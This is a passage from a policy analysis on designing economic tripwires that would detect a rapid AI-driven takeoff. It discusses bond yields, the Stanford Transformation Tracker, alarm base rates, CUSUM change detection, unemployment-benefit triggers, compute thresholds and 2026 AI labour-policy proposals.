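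A simpler reason to expect higher rates once a takeoff is under way is that capital would earn a higher return. If a robot could build a copy of itself every year, few people would lend money at 3% instead of buying robots. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists both this rising return and the weaker incentive to save among its reasons for tracking interest rates.

But a bond yield responds weakly until investors are fairly confident. Suppose that growth might jump from 2% to 30% in five years' time, with the other assumptions as before. The formula then implies these yields on a ten-year inflation-protected bond:

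| Chance of the jump, according to investors | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 17.0% |

A dollar due in ten years is worth 74 cents today if growth stays at 2%, and 18 cents if it jumps. With a 10% chance of the jump, the dollar is worth 68.5 cents, which raises the yield from about 3% to 3.8%. The increase is small because investors value the bond's payment most if growth stays at 2% and they remain relatively poor.

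Other causes easily produce larger changes. The yield on ten-year US inflation-protected bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to about 2.5% in October 2023, largely because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A tripwire set at a three-percentage-point rise would have fired. Government borrowing and central banks' bond purchases also move these yields, and trading in the longest inflation-protected bonds is thin.

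The theory is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings more of the goods people already have, an extra dollar becomes less valuable to them. But if it brings new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people might want to save more to afford them, and interest rates could fall. The argument about extinction is doubtful because people who borrow heavily in the expectation that the world will end are ruined if it survives and have little time to benefit if it doesn't.

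In their original article, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. The second possibility would be a missed detection for a warning system, and nobody can rule it out from the rates alone. On July 1, 2026, the Stanford lab described ten-year real rates as elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution", and rated them mild evidence of a transformation.

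A rise in rates would be more convincing if it was largest for the years in which investors expected the takeoff. A regulator can work out the rate that investors expect for a particular period, such as 2036 to 2046, by comparing bonds of different maturities. Central banks have less influence over rates that far ahead than over next year's. But if investors expect a takeoff within three years, shorter-term bonds will respond too, making it harder to separate investors' forecasts from the central bank's decisions.

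## Setting thresholds and combining indicators

A bond yield or a chip count can trigger a policy only if someone has set a threshold for it. Someone also has to decide what to do when only some indicators have crossed their thresholds. The best existing model for this is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, because it applies one published rule to all twelve of its US data series every month.

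### Nordhaus's six tests

The tracker grew out of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021), which examines whether computing and AI would push the economy past a point after which growth rises rapidly. In the paper's model, computers and software keep getting cheaper and better. If firms can easily use them in place of workers, capital takes a growing share of income, and growth accelerates because an economy can produce more machines but not more workers. If firms can't easily replace workers, labour continues to limit output and growth settles down.

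Six tests follow from this model, and the Stanford lab kept three of them:

| Nordhaus's test | Stanford's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Dropped | Estimates are hard to keep current and to interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Kept | Faster growth in efficiency underlies a transformation |
| Capital's share of income rises | Kept | A shift from workers to machines drives it towards 100% |
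| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Dropped | The ratio could move either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Kept | AI-driven growth needs chips and software |
| Productivity growth missing from the accounts rises | Dropped for now | Nobody publishes regular estimates |

The fourth test uses the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise. The lab agrees that machines might accumulate before they raise output much, but it expects each machine to produce more and more later, which would lower the ratio. Because the ratio may rise early in a takeoff and fall later, no single threshold suits it.

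Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In one simulation, growth passed 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passed 80%, the same threshold that Trammell chose for a basic income. At the rate it had been rising, the US share would have reached 80% in about 2100.

The lab covers the three remaining tests with five series and adds seven more, including output growth, interest rates and energy use. Two of the additions follow capital's share along a whole supply chain. Suppose a $100 device contains $50 of parts. The company that assembles it pays $30 in wages and keeps $20 for its owners, while the parts maker pays $20 in wages and keeps $30. Capital's share is 40% at the assembler but 50% along the chain. Of the tracker's measures, the share along the chain comes closest to measuring the machine loop directly, because if it reached 100% in some industry, machines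 could make that industry's products, and everything needed to make them, without any human labour.

### How the tracker rates a series

The lab compares recent data with what it would expect if nothing unusual were happening:

1. It arranges each series so that a rise points towards transformation, and converts shares to logits.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for deviations that persist, since a year of unusually high interest rates often follows another.
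3. It uses the fitted model to generate an artificial history, then fits the model again to that history. The result differs a little each time, which shows how uncertain the original trend was.
4. It simulates the years after 2019 from the refitted model, but holds the trend flat at its 2010 value.
5. It repeats this many times and compares a one-year average of the real data with the same average in the simulations.

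A reading at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence. Readings between the 20th and 80th percentiles are neutral, those from the 80th up to the 95th are mild evidence, and those at or above the 95th are strong evidence. On July 1, 2026, two series were strong, four mild and six neutral:

| Rating | Series from the national accounts | Other series |
|---|---|---|
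| Strong | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets | None |
| Mild | Information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research | Ten-year real interest rate; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity; supply-chain capital share in electronics, and the highest in any industry | Growth in energy consumption |

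Only three of the twelve series come from outside the national accounts, so if statisticians fail to record a new activity, most of the tracker could miss it at once.

Small movements can also change a rating. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated interest rates neutral in June and mild in July, although its description of them stayed the same. A tripwire that fired on any change of rating would have fired in July.

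Even if every series had stayed flat since 2010 apart from random variation, each would have a one-in-five chance of reaching at least the mild category, so two or three of the twelve would probably reach it by chance. Six reached it, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the series were independent. But they overlap, and software, for instance, enters two of them directly.

The choice of 2010 is a more important reason for the high ratings. For example, a series might have a trend value of 10 in 2010, random variation with a standard deviation of 1, and a long-standing rise of 0.2 a year. The old trend alone takes it to 13.2 by 2026. The simulations hold the trend flat, so their 95th percentile is about 11.6, and the series gets a strong rating even though nothing has accelerated. The opposite error occurs if the series had been falling by 0.2 a year, which would take it to 6.8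 by 2026. If it suddenly turned round and reached 9 instead, that would be a striking break, but the rule would count it as contradictory evidence because 9 is still low by 2010 standards.

The lab chose this deliberately, so that a persistent trend counts as evidence and a declining series has to regain lost ground before it counts. That is reasonable for judging how far an economy has moved towards full automation. But a takeoff tripwire has to detect acceleration, so it should compare each series with a continuation of its old trend. Publishing both ratings would take almost no extra work.

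### What one alarm is worth

The tracker rates series one at a time, and the lab judges the overall picture informally. A law would need a rule for combining the ratings, and the choice of rule strongly affects how informative an alarm is.

Suppose that a takeoff has a 5% chance of starting in any given year. An indicator fires in 70% of the years in which one starts and in 5% of ordinary years. Over 2,000 such years, takeoffs start in 100 and the indicator catches 70 of them. It also fires in 95 of the 1,900 ordinary years:

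chance that an alarm is real = 70 ÷ (70 + 95) = 42%

A 5% false-alarm rate sounds low, but most alarms are false because ordinary years are so much more common. Now suppose a regulator has three such indicators, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Takeoffs caught, out of 100 | False alarms in 1,900 ordinary years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 70 | 95 | 42% |
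| Any one of three | 97 | 271 | 26% |
| Two of three | 78 | 14 | 85% |
| All three | 34 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

Requiring two of three indicators to cross their thresholds catches more takeoffs than relying on a single indicator, because the alarm can still go off when one indicator fails. It also produces far fewer false alarms, because two indicators rarely give false signals in the same year by chance. Requiring all three makes an alarm almost certain to be correct but misses two-thirds of takeoffs.

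Which rule is best depends on the response. Acting on an alarm makes sense if:

chance it is real × harm avoided > chance it is false × cost of acting needlessly

If the probability that a response is needed is 26%, the harm it would avoid has to be at least 2.8 times the harm a needless response would do. At 85%, it only has to be about a fifth as large. Any one of the three indicators could therefore trigger a mild measure, such as making companies report monthly instead of quarterly, but a more burdensome one, such as limits on new data centres, should wait for two.

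These figures also depend on the example's 5% starting probability, which people disagree about. After a two-of-three alarm, someone who had put the yearly chance of a takeoff at 1% should raise it to 52%, while someone who had put it at 20% should raise it to 96%. They can still agree on how strong the evidence is. An alarm from one indicator is 14 times as likely in a takeoff year as in an ordinary one (70% ÷ 5%), and a two-of-three alarm is 108 times as likely. A law could specify that ratio without requiring people to agree on the yearly chance of a takeoff.

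A law that sets a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm also needs to specify the period that limit covers. If an agency ran the test every month with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the errors were independent, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

### When one boom sets off everything

The jump from 42% to 85% requires the indicators to be independent. If a single investment boom drives all three, they fire together or not at all, so a second alarm adds no information and the chance that the alarms are real is still 42%.

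Even partial dependence among the indicators makes a combined alarm much less reliable. Suppose each indicator still has a 5% false-alarm rate, but a boom sets off all three in 4% of ordinary years. A two-of-three alarm is then real only about 51% of the time. If such booms occur in only 1% of ordinary years, it is real 74% of the time. Rare booms have this large an effect because the two-of-three rule eliminates nearly all other false alarms.

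The United States already has a boom of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), describes a sharp rise in investment in data centres and the equipment inside them. Prices of direct inputs such as memory chips have climbed. The boom also adds to electricity use and to the stock of AI chips. Four indicators from four different sources would therefore rise together, and a regulator who treated them as independent would be badly overconfident.

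But Carollo and colleagues also found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity appeared small, and that the recent pickup in US productivity probably had causes older than generative AI. This suggests that it is better to pair an indicator of inputs with an indicator of results, because an investment boom increases the buildings, chips and power that go into AI but doesn't by itself speed up research or make legal work cheaper. A rule that required one of each would probably not have been triggered in mid-2026, whereas a rule that required any two input indicators would have been.

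A regulator could partly check whether two indicators are dependent by measuring how often they have risen together in the past. But indicators that seemed unrelated for twenty years can still start moving together when AI becomes the main customer for chips, power and construction at once.

### What a year's delay costs

Even a correct alarm loses value while people wait for it. If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, then:

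growth during the delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

A stock of chips that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold in 12 months. A response could take that long even if no one is negligent. Collecting and publishing the data might take two months, waiting for a confirming reading three, and putting the response into effect seven.

The threshold has to allow for the delay between the tripwire firing and new rules taking effect. Suppose a government wants rules in force by the time the world has 200 million H100-equivalents. If the delay is 12 months and the stock keeps growing at its past rate, the tripwire has to fire at about 80 million. But a takeoff might shorten the doubling time during the delay. If it fell to six months, the stock would quadruple to about 320 million before the rules took effect. A threshold that assumes past growth will continue is therefore too high for a takeoff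 that speeds up growth.

Some of the delay comes from the statistical methods. The one-year average of a steadily rising series trails the latest reading by about six months, so the smoothing that reduces noise in the Stanford tracker would delay a tripwire by about that long. Requiring a second reading to confirm the first adds three months if companies report quarterly and a full year if they report annually. In Chan and colleagues' calculation for fully automated research, the efficiency of training software doubles three times in 10.5 months, so annual confirmation would come too late to be useful.

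### Adding up small surprises

Waiting for one dramatic reading is a slow way to detect a change. Several readings that are each slightly too high can be just as convincing together. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and factories use for quality control, keeps a running total of these small surprises:

new total = old total + (reading − usual value) − allowance

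If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up, and people usually set it at half the size of the change they want to catch.

Suppose electricity use at large computing sites normally grows by 3% a month, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The allowance is 0.5 and the alarm goes off when the total passes 5. In this invented series, growth speeds up in month 4:

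| Month | Growth | Growth − 3 − 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.2% | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 4.4% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 4.2% | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 5.1% | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 4.3% | 0.8 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off in the fifth month of faster growth. By then, the doubling time has fallen from about 23 months to 15. A simpler rule that required a single reading of 6%, three standard deviations above normal, would not yet have triggered the alarm.

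The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average performance of the two rules, counting alarms in either direction:

| | CUSUM | Single reading beyond three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Readings between false alarms | 465 | 370 |
| Readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation | 10 | 44 |
| Readings to detect a shift of three standard deviations | 2.6 | 2.0 |

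CUSUM is much quicker to detect a modest change and a little slower to detect a huge one, so it makes sense to run both. But the combination could give a false alarm as often as once every 206 readings, about twice as often as CUSUM alone, unless the regulator raised both thresholds.

CUSUM's performance depends on the number of readings, so more frequent data allows faster detection. With monthly data, CUSUM would give a false alarm about once in 39 years and detect the smaller shift in about ten months. With quarterly data, detection would take more than two and a half years, nearly all of a three-year takeoff. With annual data, it would take a decade.

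No rule can avoid the trade-off between detecting a change quickly and avoiding false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which one simple threshold takes 60 readings to detect a change, while a lower one goes off before the change has happened. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) cites a proof that, when false alarms are very rare, CUSUM's worst-case delay is close to the shortest that any rule with the same false-alarm rate could achieve. The same review measures false alarms by the average time between them, because calculating the probability of a false alarm requires assuming when the change is likely to come. Legislators could use the same measure and ask for no more than one false alarm every 40 years on average.

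The basic version of the test treats monthly readings as independent, which is rarely true of economic data. A three-month heatwave, for example, would add to the total three times. Before running the test, a regulator would have to remove seasonal effects and the part of each reading that the previous month's figure predicted, much as the Stanford lab does in its model.

CUSUM also can't distinguish a takeoff from a single step up to a faster but steady pace, such as the one that followed the introduction of reasoning models. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes a test aimed at growth that feeds on itself. It compares how fast a quantity is growing with how large it has become:

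feedback = change in log(amount added per year) ÷ change in log(total)

If the chip stock doubles and yearly additions also double, feedback equals 1 and growth is exponential. If additions triple instead, feedback is about 1.6 and the doubling time is getting shorter. The alarm requires an estimate above 1 by more than its margin of error. On Epoch AI's figures for 2025, the stock tripled and additions rose 2.7-fold, so feedback was roughly 0.9 and this test would not have raised the alarm, even during the largest chip boom in history. Such a strict test needs good estimates of how growth itself is changing, which are noisy and take time to collect. It would therefore be better for confirming an alarm than for giving the first warning.

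### Calibrating for an event that has never happened

The 5% and 70% in the example were assumptions. For a real indicator, a regulator can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the proposed rule on old data and counting how often it fires. The test should use the figures agencies first published, since later revisions remove errors that would have affected a real tripwire.

Data from 1997 to 2025 cover only 29 years, so a rule that never fired in that time could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 10% a year (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate was below 5% would take 59 years without a false alarm. World chip estimates start in 2022, and four years without a false alarm would be compatible with a rate as high as 53%. Testing the same rule on other countries and technologies, such as solar panels, smartphones or China's industrial boom, provides more cases, though a worldwide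 recession or boom would affect many of them at once.

The detection rate is harder to estimate because there is no past takeoff to test a rule against, but a rule can be tested on simulated ones. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths for the US economy to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A good rule should fire early on the extreme path and never on the modest one.

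Trammell's 80% threshold fails this check. On the extreme path, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so capital's share rises only to 55%. Nordhaus's simulation reached comparable growth only when capital's share was near 80%. A designer who tests a threshold against only one model can therefore miss that it would be useless if the other model is closer to the truth.

The scenarios should therefore come from people who disagree about how a takeoff would happen. Davidson's simulations include takeoffs that last less than a year. Binder describes an economy that builds robots and power plants, while Kokotajlo imagined AI that changes the balance of power before it affects output. A designer could set the thresholds using some of these scenarios, test them on the rest, and publish the detection rate for each type of takeoff. A single average would hide the failure of a rule that catches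 every robot boom but no software takeoff. The tests would still cover only the kinds of takeoff that people have thought of.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) is more pessimistic, noting that AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier. It recommends using indicators to structure continuing assessment rather than "pre-committing to specific responses". The history is a good argument against capability thresholds, since people set them by guessing which abilities would matter. It is a weaker argument against thresholds on acceleration, which measure what defines a takeoff. Continuing assessment also takes time, which would be scarce in a fast takeoff. Poor calibration is a better reason to attach mild, reversible responses to the early thresholds than to attach none.

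### A mix that covers all three loops

A rule that requires two of three indicators to fire can fail badly if each indicator tracks a different feedback loop. Suppose one tracks software research, one chips and one robots, and a takeoff begins in software alone. The software indicator has a 70% chance of firing, but the other two each have only their usual 5% chance of firing by accident. Assuming the indicators fire independently, the rule detects 7% of such takeoffs, compared with 78% when all three have a 70% chance of firing.

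The remedy is to look for agreement within a loop and let an alarm in any one loop count. The indicators within each group should come from different sources and include at least one measure of results:

| Loop | Early indicators | Evidence of results | Cause to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Computing used to run AI for research; ratio of computing costs to researchers' pay | Speed of model improvement, measured by outsiders | A new training method that gives a one-time gain |
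| Chip | Deliveries of chipmaking tools; wafer capacity | Computing capacity in service; rent for a fixed type of chip | Stockpiling or an investment boom |
| Machine | Capacity of robot and parts factories | Industrial electricity use; falling prices for labour-intensive goods | Recovery from a recession; subsidies |

With three independent indicators in each loop, a two-of-three rule for each loop, and the same error rates as before, this arrangement would catch 79% of takeoffs that began in a single loop. About 66% of alarms would be real. That is lower than 85% because any of the three groups could raise a false alarm, but the system could now detect the fastest kind of takeoff. Finding nine independent indicators is unrealistic, so the actual share of real alarms would be below 66%.

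GDP, interest rates and the capital share can stay in the system as supporting evidence, since they respond to any loop that gets far enough. Payroll records could add a faster measure of results. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), updated monthly, reports employment trends for a fixed group of 25,000 US firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and April 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 3.8% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. For workers of all ages, the gap was much smaller, with growth of 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The cause is disputed, and the lab cites research that attributes a similar decline in junior hiring to remote work. A widening gap among older workers would be harder to attribute to remote work, so it would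 make a better threshold.

Independent indicators are hardest to find for the software group, because most of the data come from a few companies that copy one another's methods. Requiring an acceleration at two companies would prevent a lucky breakthrough at one of them from setting off the group's alarm. A new training method adopted by both could still set it off, so the alarm should also require progress to keep speeding up after the first jump.

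## What existing triggers and proposals teach

Some laws already tie a response to a published number. The United States has lengthened unemployment benefits this way since 1970, and the European Union imposes safety duties on AI models based on how much computing was used to train them. Both laws have been in force long enough to reveal problems that only appear in practice, although neither was designed to detect a takeoff. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the politician Alex Bores each proposed triggers for AI's effects on workers, but most of these still don't specify a number.

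### Extended Benefits

Most US states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A programme called Extended Benefits adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high, without a new vote in Congress. As Bell, Hedin and colleagues explain in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (2021), a state can qualify in four ways:

| Indicator | Which states use it | Threshold | Extra weeks |
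|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant rate, 13-week average | All | 5%, and at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
| Claimant rate, 13-week average | Those that choose to | 6% | 13 |
| Unemployment rate, three-month average | Those that choose to | 6.5%, and at least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Unemployment rate, three-month average | Those that choose to | 8%, with the same comparison | 20 |

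The claimant rate is the share of insured workers drawing regular benefits. It is usually below the unemployment rate, because many unemployed people don't qualify or don't apply. A state that relies on it can therefore have high unemployment well before the claimant rate reaches 5%, and the 13-week average delays the trigger further. Only ten states had adopted the unemployment-rate triggers before the pandemic, so two people who lost their jobs in equally depressed states could get different benefits.

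The economist Gabriel Chodorow-Reich argues that the programme rarely switches on because its thresholds are very strict and states can easily opt out of them. Wenger and Walters (2006), in *Why triggers fail (and what to do about it)*, had already concluded that the triggers failed as a policy tool and that minor adjustments were unlikely to help. Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions on top of the automatic ones.

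The programme has also switched off while people still needed it. Since 1980 the claimant rate has left out anyone whose benefits come from an extension. When unemployment lasts, people use up their regular benefits and move to an extension, so the claimant rate falls even if they haven't found jobs. Minnesota's official rate dropped to 4.80% in late 2020, which ended the state's extra weeks of benefits. Bell and colleagues calculate that the rate would have been 7.41% with people on extensions included. By April 2021 the same flaw had ended extended benefits early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been drawing them.

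The same flaw had already hurt California in May 2012, when nearly 100,000 people lost their extra weeks of benefits. If the claimant rate had included people on extensions, the extra weeks would probably have lasted until September. The comparison with earlier years also contributed, because unemployment no longer exceeded any comparison year's rate by 10%. Unemployment was 9.7% when the extra weeks started in March 2009 and 10.9% when they stopped. For 10.9% to pass the test, the rate in one of the comparison years had to be 9.9% or lower.

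This comparison with earlier years resembles the acceleration thresholds that suit a takeoff, and California's experience shows that such thresholds are no longer met once a situation stops getting worse, however bad it is. If a takeoff tripwire required continuing acceleration, the government would withdraw its response once growth settled at, say, 100% a year. Acceleration is a good reason to start a response, but the government should not end the response just because growth has stopped accelerating.

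### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm devised a much simpler trigger in 2019, when she worked at the Federal Reserve. It fires when this figure reaches 0.50 percentage points:

Sahm reading = latest three-month average of unemployment − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

Sahm designed her rule to start payments, though most people know it as a recession signal. *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, her proposal published by The Hamilton Project, recommended sending everyone a lump sum as soon as the rule fired, with the payments totaling 0.7% of GDP. Payments would continue in later years only if unemployment had risen by at least two percentage points in total. Congress never adopted the plan.

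The Sahm rule has a better record than any AI indicator is likely to have for decades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*, it fired by the fourth month of all nine US recessions since 1960. It fired before two of them began, and in November 1976 it fired without any recession.

The Sahm rule gave another false alarm in July 2024. Unemployment rose to 4.3%, which brought its three-month average to 4.13%, 0.53 points above the 3.60% low of the previous 12 months. No recession followed. If Sahm's proposal had been law, the government would have sent out about $200 billion, though the two-point condition would have prevented a second payment.

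Sahm had doubted the signal from the start, telling Fortune (2024) that swings in the labour supply, including a recent rise in immigration, might have distorted it. Unemployment usually climbs in a recession because employers cut jobs, but it can also climb because more people start looking for work, and the rule does not distinguish between the two. Sahm had plenty of data from nine recessions for choosing the threshold, but that didn't protect the rule from a cause that had mattered less in the past.

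The alarm looks less mistaken in hindsight. In early 2026 Sahm wrote in *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession* that revised figures would show much weaker job growth in the summer and autumn of 2024 than first reported. The unemployment rate had shown a real slowdown before the employment figures did. Whether the payments would have been wasted therefore depends on whether they were meant only for recessions or for any weak job market, and a law would have to specify that in advance.

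FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, the official record, is also missing a value for October 2025, because a federal government shutdown stopped the survey that measures unemployment. A political deadlock can therefore disable an automatic trigger that was meant to work during one.

### Compute thresholds in law

The best-known trigger in AI law is in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025.

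When EU negotiators settled on the training-compute threshold in late 2023, GPT-4 was one of very few models thought to exceed it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30. A fixed threshold was bound to cover more models as training runs grew, and most of the added models were no longer at the frontier.

Better software causes the opposite error, because a capable model can now stay below the line. Researchers estimate the computing used in training with a rule of thumb:

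operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each piece of text × pieces of text

The V3 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests, but its training took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. That figure is based on 14.8 trillion tokens of training text and the 37 billion parameters used for each token. Korinek and McKelvey used an estimate that the computing needed for a given result falls by two thirds a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take less than 4 × 10²³ in 2026. Lowering the threshold to keep up would also catch many harmless models.

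The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it had not done so when the duties took effect. The threshold determines only how a model is classified by default. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, or accept a developer's argument that a model above it doesn't pose one.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold, requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models thought to have used that much. California's SB 53, signed later that year, also uses 10²⁶. It requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027, though the legislature would still have to act on them.

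These thresholds classify models one at a time, and the thirtieth model to cross one triggers the same duties as the first, so none of them detects a takeoff. They do show that companies can operate under a trigger based on their own technical records.

### Three proposals from 2026

OpenAI released its ideas on April 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Two weeks later Alex Bores, a New York Democrat then running for Congress, announced an "AI Dividend". Anthropic released its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) in June.

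| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Unemployment rate, with wages, participation and others watched alongside | "AI-driven disruption", undefined | Falling labour force participation, squeezed wages in affected sectors, or rising AI-driven productivity without matching job growth |
| Number | About 5%, about 10%, and above historical peaks | None | None |
| Response | Rises from training and savings accounts to longer benefits, then long-term income replacement | Cash, training and wage insurance | Payments to Americans, training, and AI oversight |
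| Who decides | Not settled; a new government unit would flag early signals | Not stated | Economic conditions, "not political discretion" |

Only Anthropic gives numbers, and its highest tier is vague because it refers to a "historical peak" in unemployment. That could mean 14.8%, the highest US rate in the monthly series that begins in 1948, or about 25%, the rate economists estimate for the Depression. The two differ by about 17 million workers.

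The 10% tier is clearer, but unemployment can also reach it in an ordinary recession. US unemployment hit 10% in 1982, 2009 and 2020, and AI caused none of these rises. Longer unemployment benefits are useful whatever caused the layoffs. But at this level Anthropic would also support rules that slow how quickly firms replace workers. In a recession caused by a banking crisis, such rules would do nothing about the cause and might hold back the recovery.

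Anthropic recognizes that a temporary shock calls for temporary help, while a lasting fall in the demand for workers calls for a permanent response, and that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse. The unemployment rate could be 10% in either case, so it can't show which response is needed.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests support that expands automatically when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but doesn't define any. This is understandable, since OpenAI described the whole list as exploratory in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). OpenAI also proposes help for workers in particular industries. The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* objects that this recalls Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct programme whose narrow eligibility rules excluded many people. If a trigger were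 limited to one industry, someone would also have to show that AI, rather than a fall in demand, caused the job losses there.

Bores goes further than OpenAI by naming the data series that would trigger the dividend. His *AI Is Moving Fast* calls the dividend an insurance policy that activates when any of three conditions holds. The conditions have no numerical thresholds, so it is hard to tell whether they already hold. US labour force participation fell from about 67% in 2000 to below 63% in 2014, partly because the population was ageing, and a "sustained decline" could describe that fall too. Productivity grew by about 2.5% over the year to early 2026 while hiring was weak. Carollo and colleagues suspect that the productivity gains have causes older than generative AI. If so, the gains would not trigger the dividend under a law that required them to be "AI-driven". But an official would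 then have to decide how much of the growth AI caused, and Bores wants to avoid that discretion.

Part of Alex Bores's funding plan needs no statistics. The government would receive warrants, which are rights to buy shares in AI companies at a fixed price far above today's. The warrants would be worth exercising only if the companies became enormously successful, so the money would arrive roughly when a takeoff made it necessary. Share prices can also soar in a bubble or because a company beat its rivals, but the public would collect whatever the cause, and no one would have to prove that a takeoff was under way. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reports that he would also tax AI use and reduce tax breaks for AI investment that leads to less work.

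### Why unemployment would warn too late

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that if growth and unemployment rose together, high unemployment would be the strongest sign that much of society wasn't sharing in the gains. This is a narrower claim than saying unemployment would detect a takeoff. It makes unemployment a sensible trigger for paying benefits, but a poor one for anything that has to happen before AI spreads through the economy.

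Research automation can advance far without changing the unemployment rate, because AI companies employ few people and may hire more researchers until no bottlenecks remain. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) described US unemployment as low in June. By August, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision. The machine loop could even reduce unemployment at first if companies needed people to build the factories.

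In the extreme path of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, nearly a fifth of cognitive workers are unemployed by 2030. If cognitive workers made up half the labour force and unemployment among everyone else stayed at 4%, the overall rate would be about 12%. That would trigger Anthropic's second tier, but by then GDP growth of 15% a year would also be a clear sign of takeoff.

The rate can also fall as conditions get worse, because it counts only people who are looking for work. Suppose that 15 workers out of 100 are unemployed, and 8 of them give up the search:

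unemployment before = 15 ÷ 100 = 15%

unemployment after = 7 ÷ 92 = 7.6%

The unemployment rate has dropped from above its post-war peak to below Anthropic's second tier, even though nobody has found a job. Minnesota's claimant rate failed in a similar way. Anthropic's description of its highest tier says some people eventually stop looking for work, so the threshold for that tier should use the share of working-age people who have jobs, which would stay just as low when people gave up.

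### Entry-level jobs

Employers may stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone, in which case young people would feel the effects first. Sahm told Fortune (2026) in January that she worried about people who couldn't find work while policymakers were reassured by the lack of layoffs. An indicator based on entry-level hiring might therefore move before unemployment does.

The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used ADP's payroll records. They compared workers in the same firm whose occupations were more or less exposed to AI, so that a bad year for the firm wouldn't affect the result. In the first version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. In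 the Stanford lab's later figures, also from ADP's records, the gap for young workers was still growing in April 2026.

Critics accept that the decline happened but dispute the cause. The decline began around the time ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had put such tools to serious use. The Federal Reserve was then raising interest rates at the fastest pace in decades, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of shocks that hit all its staff equally, but a software company that needs to save money may cut junior programmers first. Remote work, which makes new staff harder to train, is another possible cause.

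In Denmark, by contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found almost no effect on pay or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. It linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to records of their pay and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. But Denmark's labour market differs from America's, and an average across all ages could hide losses among the youngest workers. The original data in both studies also predate the AI agents of 2026. Brookings found no consensus so far on how AI has affected jobs.

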